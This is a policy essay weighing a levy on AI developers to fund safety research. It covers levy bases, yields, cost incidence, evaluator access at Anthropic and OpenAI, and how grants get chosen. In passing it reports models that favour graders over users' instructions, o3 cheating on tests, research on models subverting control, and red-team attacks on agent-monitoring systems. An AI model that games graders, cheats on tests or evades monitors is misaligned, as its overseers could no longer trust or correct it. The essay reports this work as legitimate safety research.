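The British government has promised a formal review of the gambling levy by 2030. Ministers set the rates through regulations and can change them if Parliament approves. The Gambling Act lets the levy fund only projects on gambling addiction, other gambling harm, and the aims of gambling regulation, such as keeping crime out of the industry. A minister could not lawfully spend the levy on roads, but could move money from research to treatment or to some work against illegal gambling.

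The law protects the research share less than it protects the levy as a whole. Ministers chose to give research 20%, and they could choose a lower figure without changing what operators pay. If the levy raised £120 million and the research share fell to 15%, researchers would lose £6 million a year, a quarter of their levy funding. Ministers would be tempted to move that money to treatment, because patients on a waiting list attract more sympathy than a delayed study.

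No minister appears to have proposed diverting the levy money from gambling harm. The pressure so far has mostly come from charities, academics and campaigners who disagree about who should receive it. Operators will probably use the review to argue for lower rates, particularly after the rise in online gaming duty. A government could also keep the levy but block research spending by having the Treasury refuse consent.

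If the review finishes in 2030, ministers will have to judge the programme before some of its most expensive studies have produced results.

### What seems to help a fund last

A standing appropriation helps protect a programme because opponents have to pass a law to stop the money, rather than just block the next budget. So far this has saved PCORI's 2027 funding. But the oil and gas research fund also had a standing appropriation, and Congress still repealed it. This protection works best when control of Congress is divided or the programme's opponents have other priorities, and is much weaker against a determined majority.

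A nonprofit recipient makes it harder for the executive to stop research by dismissing staff. This matters for the legally cautious design, in which an existing science agency awards the grants. According to AcademyHealth, the administration was considering a new board in September 2026 that would give White House budget officials a part in final grant decisions at the National Institutes of Health. A nonprofit could still lose its funding if the Treasury delayed payments, and the oil and gas programme ended even though a nonprofit consortium managed most of its research.

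Organised beneficiaries can persuade legislators. Over 260 health organisations, including hospitals, universities and insurers, asked Congress to fund the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 2027, and the Senate committee proposed nearly as much as the year before. They had much less influence over the officials cancelling grants. In California, anti-smoking groups went to court to protect the research money and won because voters had written the earmark into a law that legislators could not freely amend. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament can bind its successors in that way.

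Payers who gain from the research can be a fund's strongest defenders, as Australian farmers have been. Such support is not always enough. Many gas companies valued GRI's work, but competition made the surcharge too expensive for some pipelines. AI developers might defend a fund that gave them better safeguards, but they would have less reason to defend one whose research showed that their models were dangerous. The tobacco case suggests that an industry in that position may prefer to see its money spent on something worthy but less threatening.

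An AI fund could reduce the damage from a later cancellation by setting aside the full cost of each study at the start. Suppose it has $100 million a year and each study costs $1 million a year for five years. It could start 100 studies in the first year by relying on future income, but all of them would be at risk if the money stopped. If it reserved the full $5 million for each study, it could start only 20, but those 20 could finish. The money would have to be legally committed to the researchers or already held by a nonprofit, because a later government could easily take back a reserve held in a government account.

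## What an AI levy could be charged on and what it would raise

A research fund can set aside the full cost of its studies only if its income is large and fairly steady. The size and steadiness of an AI levy's income would depend mostly on what the levy is charged on. Lawmakers could charge developers based on their revenue, profit, research spending, computing power, tokens or users. Each of these bases would miss some companies and give the rest a reason to keep that figure low.

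### Revenue and profit

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A year at that level would bring in $68 billion in revenue, and a levy of 1.1%, the top rate of Britain's gambling levy, would raise about $750 million. Britain allocates a fifth of its levy to research, and the same share here would be about $150 million. A levy that funded only research could raise that amount at 0.22%.

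OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The table treats both companies the same way.

| Developer | Third-quarter revenue × 4 | Levy at 1.1% | Research share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $748 million | $150 million |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $440 million | $88 million |
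| Both | $108 billion | $1,188 million | $238 million |

A levy on operating profit would have raised nothing from either company that quarter. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but a 1.1% levy on that would have raised only about $11 million. To raise as much as a 1.1% levy on second-quarter revenue, the rate on profit would have had to be 13%.

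Profit also depends heavily on which costs a company counts. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its own adjusted measure, which leaves out pay in shares as well, gives a profit of about $2.6 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. A company that owed a levy on profit would argue for the measure that showed the lowest profit.

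Revenue leaves less room for dispute, but companies could still reduce the amount they report. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. A developer that records the full $100 as revenue owes $1.10, while one that records only its $80 share owes $0.88. A developer could also trade access to its models for computing power and receive little cash, or sell AI as part of a larger package and assign most of the price to the other items. The law would need rules for valuing such deals.

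A revenue levy discourages low-margin sales the most. It takes about 2% of the profit on a sale with a 50% margin, but more than half on a sale with a 2% margin. It also charges nothing to a developer that has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold it.

### Research spending and computing power

A levy on research spending would apply to a developer even before it sold anything. A 1.1% levy on the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 would have raised $209 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act contains a possible definition of such spending, which covers developing, training and modifying AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

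But the definition also includes security and evaluation, so a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would pay a larger levy. Exempting safety work would tempt developers to relabel ordinary research as safety work, just as a tax credit might. A developer could also move its research to another country. And the levy would discourage useful AI research as well as dangerous research.

Computing power is perhaps the easiest base to connect to risk. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax to fund oversight could be charged on the computing used for frontier training, because that training creates the need for oversight. They also warn that taxing all training would discourage ordinary businesses from adapting a model to their own needs. A computing levy would therefore need a threshold to exempt small training runs.

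American laws and bills mostly set that threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used considerably less, and the figures include the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. These models therefore fall below the threshold even under the FRONTIER Act, which counts those stages too.

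How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it only decides which companies pay, one model above 10<sup>26</sup> is enough to make a company liable. Kaplan's statement concerned most Claude models, not all, so Anthropic could easily still have to pay. If the levy applies separately to each model above the threshold, Anthropic would owe nothing on most of the year's Claude models, and developers would have a reason to keep their next model just below the threshold.

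Lowering the threshold would help for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by using about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later, and fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> after about fifteen months. The new model would then also fall below the lower threshold that Anthropic favours. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because the official reviewing the threshold would have to take better algorithms into account but could only raise the threshold, not lower it.

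According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't easily check this because developers normally keep their training figures secret from competitors, so a tax authority would need the power to inspect their records.

A levy on training runs alone would also raise very little. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations an hour. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations then costs about $143 million, and 1.1% of that is $1.6 million. Ten such runs a year would yield $16 million, compared with $748 million from a levy on Anthropic's revenue. A levy that also covered the computing developers use for experiments and for serving customers would raise far more, but it would be much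 like a tax on data centres.

The effect on safety is also uncertain. A computing levy encourages developers to find more efficient algorithms. If those algorithms spread, more people will be able to train dangerous models cheaply.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that tax policy should stay flexible and not rely on one forecast of what AI will do. The article is about taxes meant to protect workers, but the problem with the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold suggests the same caution for a research levy.

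### Tokens and users

Tokens seem a convenient base for a levy because developers already count them to bill customers, but a fixed charge per token would quickly become too large relative to the price. Token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. If a million tokens cost $1, a one-cent levy on them is 1% of the price. After a 200-fold fall, the same tokens cost half a cent and the levy is twice their price.

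Developers also decide how their models divide text into tokens. A developer that made each token cover twice as much text would halve what it owed under a per-token levy without doing any less business. Representative Greg Casar, whose tax bill uses both tokens and sales revenue as measures, told DealBook in an interview reposted by TaxProf Blog that using two measures would stop this kind of gaming.

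*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also argues against a levy on tokens, on the grounds that they are an accounting unit and don't measure value. Its economic model contains no tokens, so it can't test the problems with prices and gaming. The paper is more favourable to a levy on revenue and discusses a suggested rate of around 3%, at which Anthropic alone would owe about $2 billion a year.

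A token levy has the advantage over a revenue levy of also covering free services, such as a chatbot that a developer gives away to attract customers. It therefore discourages developers from offering free access, and from letting models work through a problem at length before answering, since that uses more tokens.

A fee per user would have a similar effect. The fee that supports PCORI, the medical research institute, is $3.84 a year per insured person. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users had come into question. If the count is right, the PCORI rate would cost OpenAI $4.6 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its annualised revenue. A fee of 12.5 cents per user would raise $150 million.

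A chatbot company may not know how many people it serves, whereas an insurer knows whom it covers. One person can have three accounts, and an office can share one. Anthropic's business customers build its models into their own products, so Anthropic may never deal with the people who use them. Some programs run for hours with no obvious user. A per-user fee would therefore fall mainly on popular consumer chatbots, which are not necessarily the most dangerous systems.

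### Companies and models that a levy would miss

No single levy base covers every developer. The next table assumes that a country charges a levy on revenue, tokens and users according to where the customer is, and on research and computing according to where the work happens.

| Base | Developer making a loss | Free chatbot without advertising | Free model that anyone can download | Foreign developer selling in the country |
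|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Pays | Escapes | Escapes | Pays |
| Profit | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Pays only on profit taxable there |
| Research spending | Pays | Pays | Pays if developed there | Escapes if it works abroad |
| Computing for training | Pays | Pays | Pays if trained there | Escapes if it trains abroad |
| Tokens | Pays | Pays | Escapes | Pays |
| Users | Pays | Pays | Escapes | Pays |

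Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to charge for because the developer may earn nothing from them and cannot count the tokens or users. A country could charge companies that run such models for paying customers, but not a business that runs one on its own computers. Faivre and Cen mention exempting open-weight models as one option for a tax aimed at harms caused by the pursuit of profit. Such an exemption is harder to justify for a safety levy, because a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it.

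A levy on group revenue would charge large, diversified companies for business other than AI. Google belongs to Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. A 1.1% levy on the whole group would be about $4.4 billion, nearly six times Anthropic's bill. xAI is part of SpaceX, as Ramzanali notes, so a group-wide levy would also apply to revenue from rocket launches. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer but harder to calculate, because nobody pays separately for the AI answers in Google's search results, and the advertisements beside them might have sold anyway.

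Whether a levy is charged on a group's whole revenue or only on its AI revenue could easily matter more than the rate. A levy on group-wide profit would be particularly odd, since Alphabet would pay on its advertising profits while Anthropic and OpenAI would pay nothing.

The best compromise is probably to levy AI revenue, with a minimum based on the value of the tokens a company processes. Casar's bill does roughly this, charging the higher of two amounts. A company then couldn't reduce its levy much by giving AI away or bundling it with another product. But officials would still have to estimate the value of tokens that nobody buys.

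### What one state or country could collect

A single government could levy only business connected with its territory. If customers in New York supplied 8% of Anthropic's revenue, a 1.1% state levy would raise about $60 million, of which research would receive $12 million. If American customers supplied 60%, a federal levy on domestic sales at the same rate would raise about $450 million, with $90 million for research. These percentages are illustrative.

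Charging a levy by the customer's location makes it much less useful for companies to move servers or headquarters abroad. *Position* (2026), which defends token taxes, makes this argument and adds that countries with no AI developers could also collect money. It proposes exempting companies below a revenue threshold to protect small firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* similarly finds that a levy on sales in Britain would raise the same revenue whether the servers were in London or Oregon.

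The AI Daily Brief is less optimistic, reporting the objection that American businesses would buy from foreign providers to avoid a token tax. A levy on all sales to American customers would also apply to those providers, though the government might not be able to collect it. Small foreign resellers might be hard to find, but a large bank is unlikely to trust one with its data just to save 1.1%.

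Countries outside the United States face a further obstacle, because most of the companies they would charge are American. Canada dropped its tax on the revenue of large digital companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. A levy for safety research would be smaller and might look less like an attack on American companies, but a government that needed a trade deal could drop it just as quickly.

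### Few payers and volatile revenue

Anthropic would supply 63% of the money in the two-company estimate. If it won a legal exemption or lost its customers to a rival that didn't pay, the fund would lose most of its income. No single farmer or health insurer provides nearly as large a share of the levy on their industry. Officials might also hesitate to upset the company paying for most of the research.

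Revenue can also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At the same rates, its yearly contribution to research would have been about $12 million then, compared with $150 million a year later. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from 144% in the quarter before.

OpenAI's changing revenue figures show how hard it would be to forecast a fund's income. In October 2026 the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore. The research share of a 1.1% levy would be $110 million on the lower figure and $154 million on the higher one. By early December OpenAI's revenue growth was reportedly stagnating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

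One solution is to charge each company on its average revenue over three years. Suppose a developer's revenue in four successive years is $10 billion, $40 billion, $70 billion and $40 billion, and the research share is 0.22% of revenue. A charge on each year's revenue would give research $154 million in the third year and $88 million in the fourth. A charge on the three-year average would give it $88 million in the third year and $110 million in the fourth. The disadvantage is that the company's bill would rise just as its revenue fell.

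### Who would bear the cost

Faivre and Cen expect developers to respond to a tax by doing less of what is taxed, switching to something else, or raising their prices. If customers paid all of a 1.1% levy, it would add 22 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, or $2.64 a year. That is less than the PCORI fee. About 53 cents of the $2.64 would go to research.

AI companies might pass a levy on to their customers, as Google and Amazon did with Britain's digital services tax. Since April 2020 the government has charged 2% on the British revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Later that year Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised the fees it charges British sellers by 2%. Both companies could do this because their customers had few good alternatives.

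AI developers probably have less freedom to raise prices. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and discounts in contracts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A 1.1% levy would have cost $187 million in the third quarter, less than a third of that reduction. If every serious competitor also owed the levy, prices might fall a little more slowly. But if customers could easily switch to an open-weight model, the developer would have to absorb more of the cost, as gas pipelines did.

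The cost would then fall mainly on investors, who are already covering the companies' losses. Some might also fall on employees, through smaller pay rises, or on chip makers and data centres if developers bought less from them. A profit levy is harder to pass on, because it usually doesn't change which price is most profitable. A token or user levy on a free chatbot can't directly raise its price, so the company would more likely add advertisements or limit free use.

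A levy that developers pass on to their customers is not necessarily unfair, since people who use AI benefit from it and arguably should help pay to make it safe. But such a levy works much like a small sales tax, so supporters should be careful about saying that developers would pay for the research themselves.

Brookings' *The future of tax policy* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, recommends taxing tokens only when final users buy them and exempting sales between businesses. Otherwise the tax can build up as products pass from one company to the next. A research levy owed only by frontier developers would mostly avoid this build-up, because the companies that buy from them would not pay it again on their own sales. Exempting sales to businesses would also greatly reduce what the levy raised. Anthropic sells largely to companies, and OpenAI's president said in November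 that businesses now supplied most of its revenue, according to Landymore.

### The yield compared with current spending

Current funding is hard to add up because governments and donors define AI safety differently. The table gives some recent figures. The American ones come from Faivre and Cen, and the British and Australian ones from Weatherall's comparison. The yearly British figure assumes that the money covers three or four years.

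| Source of money | Approximate amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2026 financial year | At least $55 million | AI research generally, with up to $10 million for its centre for AI standards and testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | $75 million to $100 million a year | Its own research and testing, and grants |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | $5 million a year | All its work |
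| Open Philanthropy, one funding round in 2025 | $40 million | Technical research by outside groups |
| 20% research share from Anthropic | $150 million a year | Whatever the law specified |

The three public programmes together total between $90 million and $160 million a year, depending on how much of NIST's work counts as safety research. Anthropic's contribution alone would be about as large as all three combined, and OpenAI's would add another $88 million. NIST asked Congress for $73 million for 2027, but even the whole increase would be small compared with what the levy would raise.

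Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest donor to AI safety research. Its 2025 round was planned to last about five months and was only part of its spending, so the table understates what philanthropists give. There is no official total. The table also leaves out developers' own safety research and funding from most governments.

Philanthropy could soon grow substantially without a levy. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion accounting charge in a single quarter for matching employees' gifts, though the money may go to many causes over several years. If a tenth of it went to AI safety research, that would be $200 million, more than the levy would raise for research from the company in a year.

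## Whether the money would produce useful AI safety research

A 1.1% levy on Anthropic and OpenAI, with a fifth reserved for research, would give researchers about $238 million a year. Money from farm and health levies could be turned into research fairly easily, because a university can breed wheat or compare two blood thinners without much help from the companies that pay. AI safety researchers, however, often need unreleased models, internal records and computing power from the companies paying the levy. They also work in a small field, where those companies can outbid anyone for staff.

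### What outsiders cannot study alone

Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, worked with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that a grader likes. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as training continued, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. Researchers can see such a trend only by testing copies of the model saved at several stages of training, and developers seldom release those copies.

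Outsiders can't get around this by training their own frontier model. At the illustrative price of $143 million for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the whole $238 million would pay for one run and part of a second, so researchers supported by the fund would have to study the developers' runs.

Developers have often voluntarily given outsiders access to their models. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its article *strengthening safety with external testing*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the developers decided how much to share, and the agreements of late 2026 show that this discretion matters.

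### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

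METR published its first big assessment under this kind of access on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

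METR also used its right to publish to disagree with its host, Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since a faster race could be dangerous, but the redactions leave readers mostly unable to check METR's opinion.

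In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that scientists outside the AI companies know too little to take part properly in debates about safety standards. Cotra argued that published evidence would let them form their own views and show which evaluators do careful work and which are too friendly to the companies.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements provide narrower access. The table lists the agreements' main terms, based on the assessors' announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

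| Assessor | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
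| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

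Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what employees reveal in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

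By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Whoever is right, OpenAI controls the models and the records, so Apollo has to work with OpenAI's interpretation unless it can persuade the company to change it.

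A larger grant would not have helped Apollo with this problem. Nor would it have restored the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### Whether a levy law should compel access

Supporters of a levy can answer that the same law should require developers to give researchers access as well as funding. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent. Researchers who want internal data on the risks of a very large online platform apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and security. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but the regulator decides whether to grant them. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models and appoint outside experts to evaluate them.

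The strongest objection is security, because every person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to steal it. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. Hundreds of university grant-holders would be much harder to protect than six people using a developer's own computers on its premises.

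A law also can't make employees helpful. Von Arx pointed out that employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing, but an engineer who resents an inspection can answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything. Voluntary agreements may produce better conversations, though the conditions on Apollo's interviews suggest that they don't always.

The best arrangement is probably to require developers to give access to a small number of vetted teams and let an independent official settle disputes over access and redactions. The fund could choose these teams, but most of its grants would go to people without this access. Lawmakers should probably write the access rules even if the levy fails, because donors already pay for evaluators who need better access.

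According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 ways governments could help evaluators who work inside AI companies, such as funding them, securing their access or protecting their independence. Its experience with METR will probably make the proposal useful, but legislators should remember that the company has an interest in who examines it and on what terms.

### Research that needs no special access

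Much safety research needs only models that anyone can download. Researchers can look inside these models, retrain them, and deliberately train in bad behaviour to see whether a test detects it. They can also study how to stop people from removing a downloadable model's safeguards. The developer's help is least important for that work, because anyone may hold a copy of the model. The best downloadable models are fairly close to the frontier. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

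Other work does not require an advanced model. Mathematicians can study whether a weaker system can reliably check a stronger one, and engineers can design chips that would let countries verify an agreement to limit training. Researchers can also test ordinary commercial chatbots and investigate incidents using public records.

A safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, and testers of public products can't see what the developer uses internally. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as saying that an AI agent's abilities depend partly on the software around the model, so a tester who examines only the model may miss them. The fund could deal with some of these problems by developing methods on open models and then asking one of the vetted teams to repeat the most important experiments on a frontier model. It could therefore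 spend a good deal of money usefully even if lawmakers refused to compel access, but it would know less about whether the results applied to the most dangerous systems.

### Research grants and the speed of AI

PCORI's studies take an average of five years from award to publication. According to its list of updates, METR completed reviews of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. By early December, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the earlier rate, a five-year study would span ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

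Some research stays useful longer than a test of one model. A proof remains valid when a company releases a new product, and a good method for detecting deception may work on several generations of models. A levy fund could reserve long grants for such work and fund the rest through faster methods.

Fast Grants is the best-known experiment in funding research quickly. Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020 to pay for research on Covid-19. Scientists could complete the application in under half an hour, and the first successful applicants had an answer within 48 hours. The programme gave out more than $50 million in over 260 grants. In a survey of recipients, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients may overstate the effect of a programme that paid them, and many already had laboratories that could start at once. But the programme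 showed that funders can support serious science with short applications and quick decisions.

AI safety funders have tried less extreme versions. For its $40 million round in 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words in the initial application and aimed to reply within two weeks. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened for applications in July 2025 and announced its first awards in February 2026. That is quick for a government, but developers can release several new models in seven months.

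A fund can also pay a team before anyone knows what the team will need to study. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Two researchers, one employed by METR and one by Redwood Research, did much the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. They could all work this quickly partly because their organisations already employed them. A levy with a standing appropriation is well suited to funding permanent teams, which don't have to wait for a grant when something goes wrong.

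Funding does less to speed up safety testing when the developer sets the timetable. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than with earlier ones. METR still noticed that o3 tended to cheat on tests, but a required minimum testing period would probably have helped it more than a bigger budget.

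### How many people could use the money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, including those employed by developers. The count is rough and now more than a year old. If employing one researcher, including computing, costs $400,000 a year, the levy's $238 million would pay for almost 600 people, about as many as McAleese counted.

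Funders couldn't hire that many good researchers at once. If the field could grow by a quarter in a year, it would add about 150 people, at a cost of $60 million. Funders would have to spend the remaining $178 million on computing or existing researchers, or save it for later. If they tried to spend it all on staff immediately, they would mostly raise salaries and hire weaker candidates.

The leading evaluators don't look especially short of money either. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Researchers may be harder to find than money, because safety organisations compete with developers for them. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, and a developer can offer an experienced researcher several times as much. Developers may also try to buy whole organisations. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI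 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Levy supporters can reasonably point to the first round of the Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications and funded about 60. Many of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but if even a tenth deserved support, more good projects were rejected than the total number funded. Applicants also came from many countries and from fields outside AI, where developers compete less fiercely for staff.

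The supply of researchers can also grow. A levy could pay for doctoral places and for people who leave the companies, such as the three safety employees OpenAI fired in the autumn. It would be sensible to start the levy at perhaps a quarter of the full rate and raise it over several years. Lawmakers could put this schedule in the original law so that the fund would not need their approval for each increase.

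### Choosing projects when experts disagree

In *TASTE*, a study published by Anthropic in August 2026, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested whether AI models could judge safety research. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

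A levy fund therefore shouldn't let AI models decide which applications to reject, even if it receives thousands. The models could still check whether an application is complete or whether somebody has already done the proposed study.

If human experts disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs, a single small panel will reject many projects that another panel would have funded. Suppose each reviewer picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time and makes mistakes independently. A majority vote of three would then be right about 87% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because reviewers from the same field tend to share opinions. The fund would do better to give money to several panels with different views, and it could draw lots between proposals that reviewers cannot separate, as some science funders already do. Even when experts agree, they may be wrong about which research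 will be useful.

AI-written applications will make reviewing harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with human papers published in 2026 in four areas of computer science. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. A panel that rewards good writing could therefore fund a lot of weak work, and would be wiser to ask applicants for a small pilot experiment.

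AI does better when someone has already defined the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

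This is a reason for a levy fund to spend less on salaries for people who adjust training methods to improve a known score, and more on computing for AI agents that can do the same work. Scarce human researchers could then focus on finding new failures and ways to measure them. The fund should also keep some of its tests secret. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on alignment tests, and using many agents could make that problem worse.

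The study also weakens the objection that there are too few people to do the research a levy would fund. If one researcher can direct many agents, a fund could use more money without hiring hundreds of people. It would still need somebody to decide which problems were worth working on, and AI did poorly at that kind of judgement in *TASTE*.

### Safety research that improves the product

Sycophancy is a safety problem that also makes a chatbot less useful to customers who want honest answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety research to have improved a product. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on this method, which later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell to millions of people.

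Goodfire's work for OpenAI has a similar double purpose. Goodfire will look inside models to monitor training, fix faults and improve alignment. Its methods could reveal a dangerous goal, but they could also show why an expensive training run is going badly. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's research on whether models try to escape control has less commercial value and is more likely to produce a finding that delays a release.

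Developers on the fund's board could vote in good faith for safety research and still spend nearly all the money on work that benefits their own products, much as levy payers on farm boards favour research that raises sales. Suppose a safety method and a test for hidden sabotage each cost $10 million to develop, and the method would earn a developer $30 million while the test would earn nothing. The developer would have good reason to fund the method without a grant. A grant for it would save the company $10 million but might produce no extra safety research, and the test would go unfunded.

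Supporters of an arm's-length levy would keep the companies that pay it off the board and have reviewers ask whether a company would do the proposed research anyway. The fund should still support some research that companies would do themselves, because a developer may keep a useful safeguard secret, and a public version would help its rivals and the users of open models. Developers are also quicker to adopt safety methods that improve their products, so a fund that avoided all research on such methods would miss some of its easiest successes.

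Some safety research could help the wrong people. A method that makes an AI agent more reliable also makes it more capable, and a detailed public test of hacking ability gives developers and criminals something to train models on. The fund would need reviewers who could recommend publishing a result without the test questions or, occasionally, not funding a project. These reviewers should not work for the developers, who would have a commercial reason to call an embarrassing finding dangerous.
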